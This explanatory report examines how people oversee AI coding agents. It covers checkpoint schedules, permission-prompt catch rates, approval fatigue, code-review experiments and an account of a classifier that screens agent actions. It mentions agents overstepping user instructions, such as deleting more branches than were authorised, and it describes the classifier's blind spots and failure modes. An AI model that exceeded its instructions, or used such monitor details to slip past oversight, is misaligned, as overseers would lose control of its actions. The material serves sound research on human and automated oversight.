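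For a team short of attention, it also matters whose time the schedule saved. Waiting for the agent made up 78% of the average task, while confirming took 13% and diagnosing 9%. With intermediate checks, each confirmation was 38% quicker but people spent more time confirming in total, which they made up for by spending less time diagnosing and waiting. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short for seven four-minute trials, so participants probably didn't sit through all of the agent's running time. Someone who does other work while an agent runs would gain less from shorter waits, and each check would interrupt that work. The experiment didn't measure the effect of those interruptions.

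Participants compared the schedule with only one alternative, a single check at the end. The researchers compared it with others in simulations, with 5,000 runs for each. Schedules that placed checks at random did badly with very few or very many checks, but the best of them was only slightly slower than the model's. When all steps are equally reliable, as they were here, getting the number of checks roughly right seems to matter more than their exact positions.

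### When redoing a step doesn't help

The model assumes that the agent can repair an error by going back and repeating the steps. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. In 35 of them, it judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough. In another 56, it traced the fault to the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated the error. Nobody reran the agents to test these judgments.

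This is less damaging to the model than it sounds, because a person also corrects the agent before it tries again. But the correction has to address the cause. Someone who looks for the first bad action may fix that action and leave the wrong plan in place. Wang and colleagues saw agents make the same mistake when correcting themselves. The agents noticed a loop and changed their next action, but kept the belief that had caused it, and the loop returned in another form. In the runs where the researchers could measure it, the typical fault began 18% of the way through, which is another reason to look early and read the plan.

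The model also assumes that people recognise an error whenever they look at it. In five of the 40 trials with the first eight participants, the person missed an error. A miss can be worse than no check, because the person treats the approved steps as correct and starts looking for the source of any later problem after them. Better displays may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but hardly improved their accuracy. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another 48 people supervised agents on live websites in four ways. The method more reliably affected how many problematic actions people faced than how well they corrected the ones they could see.

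The success rates are also out of date. Zhou and colleagues assumed that agents get between 87.5% and 93% of steps right, based on their own trials and on benchmarks from 2025 or earlier, when agents finished roughly 30% of multi-step tasks. Agents now make far fewer mistakes on tasks like these, so a team should measure its own agent's error rate before copying any of the intervals.

### A step that nobody can undo

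Suppose that step 4 in the five-step example runs the online shop's migration and deletes the duplicate charges from the live database. One way to represent this is to raise the time for redoing step 4. Raising it from 1 unit to 6 or more moves the best checks from after steps 2 and 5 to after steps 1, 3 and 5. The check after step 3 stops the agent from running the migration on top of an earlier mistake. Even with all redo times back at 1, this schedule takes 7.82 units, only 4% more than the best one.

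No such schedule protects the shop from a mistake in step 4. All of the model's checks come after a step has run, so moving them doesn't change the 15% chance that step 4 is wrong. Somebody has to read the migration before the agent runs it.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen and colleagues likewise recommend that the agent ask for confirmation when its next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside its usual scope. A team can then space its other checks by error rate and widen the gaps as the agent improves. The approval before the deletion should stay for much longer, because the possible loss is much larger.

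## Experiments on approving an agent's actions one by one

Requiring a person to approve a database deletion helps only if that person notices when the deletion is wrong. The earlier examples assumed that someone answering a permission prompt catches 30% of harmful actions. A large experiment in 2026 found a rate below 15%.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic ran the experiment while deciding whether Claude Code should default to auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no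 damage.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 143 of 1,053 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. Both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
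|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode wrongly allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses were independent of auto mode's, so the commands auto mode misses seem to be harder for people to catch too. Requiring approval from both a person and auto mode would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

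### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes the machine check in detail. Many actions are exempt. The agent can read and search files without being checked, and it can edit files inside the project folder because the user can review those edits later in the repository. Most other actions, including commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere, go to the second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier.

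The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first stage flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. The second stage also releases some actions it should block. On 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

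The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removed the output because it may contain hostile instructions from a web page or file. Putting both back made the classifier worse at catching overreach. But without them, it can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of the job it is about to cancel or made the name up.

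The classifier's instructions are to judge what a command would do, including the contents of any file that the agent has written and is now running. At the online shop, this should cover a deletion that the agent wrote into a migration earlier in the session, which a person looking only at `bin/rails db:migrate` would miss. The classifier would probably have more trouble with a migration that a colleague wrote last week, because it doesn't receive the contents of files that the agent only reads.

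The classifier also has to decide whether the user authorised the action. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. Most of the misses Anthropic examined came from this step. The classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could be from about 9% to 30%. The person who gave the instruction knows what they meant by it, so they should be able to catch mistakes about what they authorised.

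When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. The agent may also ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the run if nobody is there to ask. Permission is not enough for some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. For those, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

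A team can also write rules that require a person's approval for certain commands, and according to Anthropic's documentation, these rules still apply in auto mode. The shop could therefore leave ordinary commands to the classifier and have someone approve every migration.

### After fifty prompts

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate did not change with session length.

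Approval fatigue could explain this difference, but so could differences between the testers, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the early and late figures come from different people. The figures would be comparable if the researchers had chosen the command's position at random. Anthropic says only that the command appeared "partway through each session", not how it chose the position or how many testers were in each group. Perhaps the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, and would have missed the command at the fifth prompt too.

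If fatigue is the cause, the earlier calculation changes. Asking a person to approve the drop of a production table is worth $17 at a catch rate of 17% but only $5 at 5%, compared with $6 for the later check. A tired approver may therefore be no better than a good reviewer who arrives when most of the damage is permanent. The prompt is still worth keeping if the person spends only a few seconds on it, since $5 pays for three minutes of their time.

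The figures also show how good a filter has to be before it is better than asking about everything. Suppose a machine picks out suspicious actions for a person to approve or refuse, and the person gets so few prompts that they still catch 17% of the harmful ones. If the filter passes on a share s of the harmful actions, the two together stop s × 17% of them. Asking about everything stops 5% late in a long session, so the filter does better when

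s > 5 / 17 ≈ 29%

Late in a long session, even a filter that missed 70% of harmful actions would be a slight improvement. Because Anthropic rounded both rates, the share of harmful actions the filter must pass on to the human to break even could be anywhere from 26% to 33%. Measured against the average catch rate of 13.6%, that share rises to 80%, and in a session with only a few prompts the filter could only make things worse.

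Auto mode picked out 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, which is enough in either case. But if it had sent them all to a person who caught 17%, the two together would have stopped only 15%. Nearly all of its advantage comes from blocking actions without asking. If a user can overrule every block with one click, much of that advantage may disappear, although people might take a warning from the classifier more seriously than an ordinary prompt. The experiment didn't test this.

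### Testers with nothing to lose

The testers were working on a test project, so a mistake could not delete their own files or their employer's data. Some may have correctly assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. A developer at the online shop would have more reason to read a command that accesses the customer database, and would know more about the data in it. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual.

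Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. It doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge whether they favored its classifier. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused or the classifier blocked during the experiment. This matters because a check that refused everything would have caught every dangerous command.

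Even if developers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch 41%, which is less than half of auto mode's share.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode. If they chose manual approval for riskier work, those sessions would contain more harm even if both checks worked equally well.

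Despite these results, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Its March post even calls auto mode "arguably" a step backwards for anyone who approves every action carefully. The advice could still be right even though the testers did so badly. They were answering a stream of prompts, and nobody measured how much a person catches by opening the migration, counting the rows it would delete and checking the backup before approving one command. The table suggests that a quick glance at the prompt adds almost nothing once auto mode has allowed the action. For a live database, a team should therefore keep the machine check and give the person enough time and information to examine the command properly.

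### Rare dangers

Almost every permission prompt asks about a harmless action, and people are bad at finding rare things. Wolfe and colleagues, psychologists who study how people search images, showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that rarity alone can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30 or 40%.

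Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each set searches where about half the images contained a target against searches where far fewer did, usually 2% to 5%. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before they reported one. Their threshold rose by about 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Rarity had no clear effect on how well people could tell targets from other things.

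A higher threshold for refusing commands can by itself make a reviewer miss many harmful ones. Suppose the reviewer's impression of a command's danger follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for safe commands and 2 for harmful ones. If the reviewer refuses everything above 1, they catch 84% of harmful commands and wrongly refuse 16% of safe ones. If they refuse only commands above 2, they catch 50% and wrongly refuse 2%, even though they are just as good at recognising danger.

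If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a high threshold of about 4.5 gives the fewest mistakes, but it catches fewer than one harmful command in 100. If a missed harmful command costs $100,000 and a mistaken refusal costs $20, the cheapest threshold is about 0.2, which catches 96% of harmful commands and refuses 42% of safe ones. A person answering prompts is annoyed by every mistaken refusal but may never have seen a $100,000 loss.

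Experience may not help much, since Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. The effect was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. Developers get similar feedback whenever an approved command runs without trouble, though nobody has tested whether it works the same way. The smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which may mean researchers published striking results more readily, so the true effect is probably smaller than the average.

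Dangerous commands may also be much rarer than the targets in most of these experiments. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* examined millions of searches in which players of a game looked for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

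A filter makes harmful actions more common among the prompts a person reviews. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 actions are harmful, and a filter has the error rates that Anthropic measured on its employees' work. It would flag 83 of the harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones. If a person reviewed only the flagged actions, about one prompt in six would involve a harmful action, instead of one in 1,000, so their catch rate might rise above 17%.

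Another remedy is to plant targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, 10% of which contained one. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 extra screens and told them after each one whether it had contained a T. In a second experiment with two targets, the extra screens mainly helped students find the one that the researchers planted more often. Fake deletion prompts might therefore keep a developer alert to deletions without helping them notice a leaked password. The team could at least use the fake prompts to measure its own catch rate.

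Becker and colleagues also list several remedies that failed to remove the effect in earlier experiments, including filming people as they searched, showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at, and making them wait before answering. The last result suggests that disabling the "approve" button for a few seconds may not fix a team's prompts.

Finding a T takes no special knowledge, but a command can be hard to understand. Some of Anthropic's testers may have read the dangerous command attentively and not known what it would do, in which case restoring their attention would not have helped.

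### Familiar warnings

People also stop looking at a message they have seen many times. Psychologists call this habituation, and it could lower catch rates even if harmful actions were common. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed 102 students for three weeks as they installed and ranked phone apps from a store the researchers had built.

Before each installation, the students saw a list of the permissions the app wanted. The researchers had told them to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as permission to delete their photos, and had tested them on those four. They had also warned the students that such apps could harm the phone, and that they might lose their course credit if they installed too many. Each student saw about five lists a day, and more than a third of the lists contained a forbidden permission.

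The students refused 87% of the forbidden apps at the start and 64% after three weeks. Forbidden permissions were common throughout, so rarity can't explain the fall, and neither can ignorance of the rules. Boredom with the task might explain it, but the researchers had also randomly assigned students to see either a warning that always looked the same or one whose design kept changing. Both groups began at 87%, but refusals fell to 55% with the unchanging warning and 76% with the changing one, so familiarity with the warning's appearance accounts for a good part of the decline. This is stronger evidence of a cause than the fall among Anthropic's testers, although the experiment used phone apps and the decline took weeks.

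Two earlier experiments that Vance and colleagues summarise are closer to a long run of permission prompts. In one, people clicked quickly through the same message many times, and when its text changed, only 14% noticed at once. In the other, showing a message more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change to a third of what it had been. The fall among Anthropic's testers, from 17% to 5%, was proportionally about the same.

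The decline can begin almost immediately. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. Even the 17% that Anthropic measured early in a session may therefore come from people who had already stopped looking closely.

Vance and colleagues also tracked the eye movements and brain activity of 15 people who viewed 260 images a day, most of them security warnings, for five days. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week. A team could make its most dangerous prompts look different from routine ones and change their look from time to time, but it would still have to show the reviewer what the command does.

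### Showing what an action would do

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much difference the contents of an approval prompt make. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and split them into four groups of 20, each shown a different display. Each volunteer decided whether to approve each of 12 requests from an agent. Six requests were harmless, and six would break a limit the user had set.

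The plain prompt briefly described the action. The second display added the exact details of what would run. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The consequence display contained the same facts as the log and also stated, in a sentence or two, what the action would do combined with the earlier steps, with links to the relevant log entries. It left the person to judge whether that was allowed.

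| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 57% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 68% | 23 seconds |
| Full log | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 77% | 39 seconds |
| Consequences | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 82% | 33 seconds |

People who saw the consequences approved less than half as many harmful requests as people with the plain prompt. Most of the improvement came with the added facts, even without a summary. The evidence for the summary is much weaker. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the summary may have helped a lot or done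 slight harm. The intervals for harmless approvals and comprehension also include zero. The summary saved about five seconds per decision, though that interval only just excludes zero.

It made no difference in the hardest cases, where the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these harmful requests with either display. Both displays were also more tiring than the plain prompt, with workload scores of 43 and 44 compared with 27. Showing this much detail for every action might cause the fatigue a team was trying to prevent.

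For a dangerous action, the extra review time looks cheap compared with the harm it prevents. The consequence display took 17 seconds longer than the plain prompt, which costs 47 cents at $100 an hour, and raised the catch rate from 45% to 76%. For the table drop, with an expected loss of $100, the higher catch rate prevents another $31 of expected harm. The extra mistaken refusals would cost about $1.20 per prompt if each wastes $20.

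This assumes the catch rates would hold outside the experiment, where half of the requests were harmful. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a reviewer who still refused 14% of harmless requests would refuse about 187 harmless requests for each harmful one they stopped. Few people would keep that up, and the research on rare targets suggests that their threshold for refusing would rise. Rarity may also help explain why people caught 45% with the plain prompt here while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%, though the participants and tasks differed too. The researchers don't say whether they assigned people to displays at random, and they call their analysis exploratory.

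Hossain and colleagues also let the monitoring program behind the display block actions without asking anyone. In 120 runs with each of two small open models, this cut the number that ended in harm from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, while each model completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. In a separate test on 240 actions, half of them harmful, the program lacked the evidence to decide about eight, six of which were harmful. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a person, along with a statement of the missing evidence. The reviewer would then get few prompts, and harmful ones would no longer be rare.

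## Experiments on reviewing an agent's finished code

Someone reviewing finished code can do three things that a person answering permission prompts rarely can: see the whole change, run it and take their time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) let programmers do all three, but they still let through most of the faults that the automated tests had missed.

### Faults that pass the tests

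The researchers asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to write six short functions with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had an obvious fault that made the automated tests fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect that the researchers had planted. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Once the tests passed, they decided when to hand the code over. They knew that the tests covered only basic functionality.

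Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%), and recognised but failed to repair four more. A merge reviewer can reject a pull request without repairing anything, so 32 of 71 (45%) may be a fairer catch rate for a reviewer. Both figures are below the 60% used for a later reviewer in the earlier examples.

Participants' confidence was almost no help in judging whether the code was correct. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill mattered more, with beginners fixing 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with coding agents made no measurable difference.

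Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Fixing a defect takes time after it's found, so this difference doesn't show that slower reviewing catches more defects.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem because its 86 participants only had to judge whether assertions were correct. An assertion is a line of code that states something that should be true of a program's result. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were equally confident about both. They took an average of 123 seconds when they recognised an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one, but the study did not test whether making people slow down would help.

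About half of the assertions were incorrect, so rarity can't explain these misses. The programmers found it hard to tell correct assertions from incorrect ones. The bell curves for the two kinds were only about 0.6 standard deviations apart, compared with 2 in the earlier discussion of dangerous commands. To catch 84% of the incorrect assertions, a programmer would have had to reject about 65% of the correct ones.

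Written explanations of the assertions didn't help either. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, people judged less accurately than with a complete explanation and were more confident than with no explanation. An agent's description of its own pull request might mislead a reviewer in the same way. However, the assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models may make different mistakes.

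### The test that shows the fault

One of the tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* resembled the online shop's problem. The function had to calculate each member's total from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code treated a refund like a cancellation, so it ignored the refund instead of subtracting it. The table shows what three tests would return, using made-up amounts.

| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
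|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
| An approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $20 | $50 | $50 |
| An approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

The first test is generic and passes whether or not the code has the defect. The second tests one of the special cases in the task, but it passes too. Only the third exposes the defect. Rerunning the example in the task description, or asking the agent to check its code, might not have exposed it.

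This was the easiest of the six silent defects, and 9 of 12 people fixed it. Only 1 of 12 fixed the hardest, which was in a function that merged overlapping classes in the same room. The function used `<=` instead of `<`, so it also merged back-to-back classes. To expose the defect, a test needs a class that starts exactly when another ends. With 11 or 12 people per defect, each rate is rough, but the gap between 75% and 8% is too large to be luck.

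The researchers also traced where each of the 43 failures happened. In six, the person relied on the provided tests alone. In 23, they made only generic checks. In five, they tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered, and in another five they produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't recognise it. The last four are the failed repairs. So in two thirds of the failures, nobody had looked for any particular fault. Clearer test results would not have helped these people, because they had not thought of the refund.

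### Just after a failure

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed its tests, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came between the failure and the defect.

This is the weakest of the study's main results. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and the two groups had mostly different tasks, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. If those six people had fixed one more defect, a standard significance test would no longer have found a difference (p ≈ 0.14). The published figures may be missing such a fix. The researchers report that people fixed 40% of the 35 silent defects that came after a visible failure, which is 14, but the counts for the two groups add up to 13. People fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible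 failure, so any effect of the failure disappears in the overall average.

The evidence is stronger for a change made halfway through the session, when the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before seeing these results and 18 of 35 afterwards. The share of people making extra checks barely changed, from about 92% to about 91%, but more of the checks addressed the right risk. Every participant saw their results, so practice may explain part of the gain. One participant said the results suggested "a trap in the questions", a suspicion few reviewers have at work.

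### Telling reviewers what to look for

Researchers have tested this kind of suspicion more directly on ordinary code, without an agent. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review a change of about 140 lines. Each person's code contained one of two security flaws, assigned at random. Both flaws arose because the program didn't check what a user typed in.

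One fault allowed SQL injection, a textbook attack in which someone types text that the database runs as part of a command. In the first review, 52 of 80 people (65%) found it. The other fault let users enter a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which 14 of 66 (21%) found. People were much better at finding the fault when they had seen the pattern before.

The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where, and asked those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of 28 found the SQL injection and 7 of 52 found the unchecked number, which raised the totals to 81% and 32%. No group took a second look without the warning, so some of the improvement may have come from simply looking again. The code also contained an ordinary bug, which about half of the participants had reported the first time. Nobody reported it on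 the second look, so a warning about one kind of fault may do little to help reviewers find other kinds.

A year later, in *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave separate groups different instructions, so a second look can't explain the result. Their 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code that registered new users of a website. It wrote users' passwords to a log when a certain error occurred and protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. One group got no special instructions, and the other three knew the researchers were interested in security.

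| Instructions | Found the passwords in the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The researchers say people in the last three groups were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Counting both flaws together, the share found rose from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times, which is still a very large effect for a short instruction. The checklists added no measurable benefit, even the short one, which contained only items relevant to this code. However, groups of about 40 are too small to rule out a modest benefit.

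Many developers seem to know what a security flaw looks like but not to have security in mind when they review code. In a survey by Braz and Bacchelli (2022), only 9 developers mentioned security when asked what they focus on in code review. When asked about security directly, 111 said they always consider it.

But instructions can't give reviewers knowledge they lack. Several people who looked for security issues but missed the outdated method said they hadn't known it was unsafe. In an earlier experiment, 30 developers searched a small web application specifically for security flaws, and none found all seven. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a security instruction may help partly by making reviewers more willing to report possible flaws.

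Automated comments can also direct a reviewer's attention, but the early evidence is weak. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed code with or without an automated review to start from. Those who started from ChatGPT's review found more low-severity problems, but there were no other significant differences. Current models are far better at finding faults, so this result may no longer hold.

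Judging by these experiments, a specific request such as "Check what the migration does to existing charges" should work better for the online shop than "please review", and it takes one sentence to write. However, someone has to think of the risk first, and the reviewer may then overlook everything else. If a change carries several serious risks, the shop could assign each one to a different reviewer.

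### Code from people and code from agents

Reviewers in the security experiments had no reason to think an AI had written the code, but labeling code as AI-assisted seems to change little about how reviewers treat it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) showed 447 Microsoft engineers the same four pieces of code and randomly varied whether the label said the author had used AI. This had no detectable effect on the engineers' ratings of the code or on how many comments they wrote. Labeling the author as senior did improve the ratings.

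Butler and colleagues didn't report how many planted bugs people found, and some participants may not have noticed the AI label. The label also described a human author who had used AI, not an agent working alone. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), an experiment by Singh and colleagues also found that labeling a change as human or AI had no clear effect on whether people accepted it. The security results therefore probably apply to agents' code when the faults are similar. None of these experiments tested whether agents' faults are harder to see than people's.

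### What a fair comparison would need

Programmers fixed 39% of silent defects, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. This does not mean that merge review is three times as good as action approval.

A dangerous command is visible to anyone who reads and understands the prompt, whereas a silent defect may be one wrong character in code that otherwise works. The programmers had several minutes for each short function, could run it, and knew that the tests were incomplete. Two thirds of their tasks began with faulty code. The testers met their command partway through a coding session, among many harmless prompts. The testers were professionals, while the programmers were aged 19 to 35 and mostly rated their Python as intermediate.

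The choice of fault alone could change whether approval or a later check ranks higher. Under the earlier rule for choosing between them, if approval catches 13.6% of faults and a later check catches 39%, the two are equally good when 35% of the loss is recoverable. If the later check catches 75%, as with the refund defect, they are equally good when 18% is recoverable. If it catches 8%, as with the back-to-back classes, approval is better even when the whole loss is recoverable.

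A fair experiment would test both checkpoints with the same fault. Suppose an agent writes a migration that deletes the duplicate charges. Half of the developers, chosen at random, would encounter the migration when the agent asks to run it, and the other half when they review the pull request. Both groups would need the same share of harmful cases, the same warnings, the same consequences for a mistake and the same total review time, whether they spend it on forty prompts or on one pull request. Both should be able to open the migration file. Each checkpoint should otherwise show what it normally shows, because that difference is part of the comparison.

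The researchers would also have to score both groups by whether each person stopped the deletion, not whether they repaired the code, and by how many harmless changes they refused. *Plausible Is Not Enough* recommends that review experiments measure defects found, time, confidence and reliance on AI-written tests. The groups would have to be large. If people caught 30% of faults at one checkpoint and 40% at the other, an experiment with one fault per person would need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

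Even then, the result would apply only to harm that passes both checkpoints, as a migration does and a leaked payment key does not.

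## Where human software teams catch their defects

Nobody has run that experiment, but software companies have counted their faults for half a century, and some recorded the stage at which they found each one. Their records cover whole projects instead of ten-minute tasks, so they show how several checkpoints work together. They are less useful for our purpose because people wrote the code, and because nearly all the records give the number of faults but not how much harm each one did.

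### Inspections at IBM

The best-known early figures come from IBM. Fagan (1976), in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, describes a much more demanding procedure than today's merge review. A formal inspection takes about four people: a trained moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester. Each studies the material alone. Then they meet, and one of them talks through every piece of the logic while the group notes errors without discussing how to fix them. Meetings last two hours at most, because teams find fewer errors after that. The moderator later checks that every error on the list is fixed.

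At the insurance company Aetna, two programmers used this procedure on a program of 4,439 statements. Inspections of the design and the code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit testing, in which programmers test each part separately, found another 8. Acceptance testing and the first six months of use found none, so the inspections had caught 82% of the known errors. In a systems programming case, inspections caught about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

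Both figures are shares of the errors that people eventually noticed. A defect that nobody noticed in six months would be missing from the total, which makes the inspections look better than they were. The 82% is also the combined result of two inspections, so each one caught less. The Aetna case was a single program, which IBM had already written up in a marketing newsletter.

Fagan also measured how much time each inspection saved on part of a large operating system. Inspecting the design saved a net 94 programmer hours per thousand lines of code, and inspecting the code saved 51. A third inspection, after unit testing, took 20 hours more than it saved. That inspection checked whether the programmers had carried out their test plan, so the loss doesn't prove that late inspections are worse, but it does show that a team can lose time by adding a checkpoint that looks sensible.

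Inspection on this scale is expensive. At IBM's pace for systems programming, each person prepares at 125 lines an hour and the meeting covers 150 lines an hour. The online shop's forty-line billing fix would take four people two hours and twenty minutes in total, or about $235 at $100 an hour. At Aetna's much faster pace, it would cost about $52. In the earlier example, a merge review of forty ordinary edits was worth about $46, so even at the faster pace a formal inspection would hardly be worth the cost for routine code, though it could easily be worth it for code that charges customers.

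### How removal rates multiply

Capers Jones, a consultant who had worked on software quality at IBM, spent decades collecting figures like Fagan's. Jones (2011), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, gives the share of defects that each kind of check removes. These are some of them:

| Check | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal code inspection | 60% | 85% | 96% |
| Static analysis (a program examines the code without running it) | 65% | 85% | 95% |
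| Informal peer review | 35% | 50% | 60% |
| Automated unit testing | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| System testing | 27% | 42% | 55% |
| Trial use by outside customers | 30% | 40% | 50% |

Merge review is closest to informal peer review. Jones's 50% is not far from the 45% of silent defects that programmers recognised in *Looks Fine to Me*. It is also not far from the median of about 60% for peer reviews that *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) took from many studies. Those studies ranged from 31% to 93%, so a team can't assume that its own reviews are near the median.

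When several checks follow one another, each works on what the earlier ones missed. If the checks remove shares d₁, d₂ and so on of the defects that reach them, the share left at the end is

(1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × (1 − d₃) × …

Jones's example is a program with 5,000 defects and four rounds of testing, which remove 38%, 40%, 35% and 42%. The share left is 0.62 × 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.58, or 14%, which is about 700 defects. But repairs also go wrong. Jones assumes that 7% of them introduce a new defect, which raises the number left to about 835:

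| Round of testing | Defects found | New defects from repairs | Defects left (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | 1,900 | 133 | 3,233 |
| Function test | 1,293 | 91 | 2,030 |
| Regression test | 711 | 50 | 1,369 |
| System test | 575 | 40 | 835 |

(Jones's own table ends with 613, because it subtracts the new defects where it should add them.)

Four rounds of testing therefore let through about one defect in six. An informal review that removes half of the defects would cut the 835 to about 446, and a formal inspection that removes 85% would cut it to about 175. Jones compares this project with one that removes 98% of its defects, but that project also starts with fewer defects and has better tests and fewer bad repairs. Adding only the formal inspection would raise the first project's removal rate to 96.5%.

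The order of the checks affects how much work people have to do, but not how many defects are left, since multiplication gives the same answer in any order. Reviewers who read the code before the tests would find 2,500 defects, and somebody would have to deal with each of them. If they read it after the tests, they would find about 417. Either way, the program would ship with 446 defects. If the tests run automatically, a team short of attention should run them before anyone reads the code.

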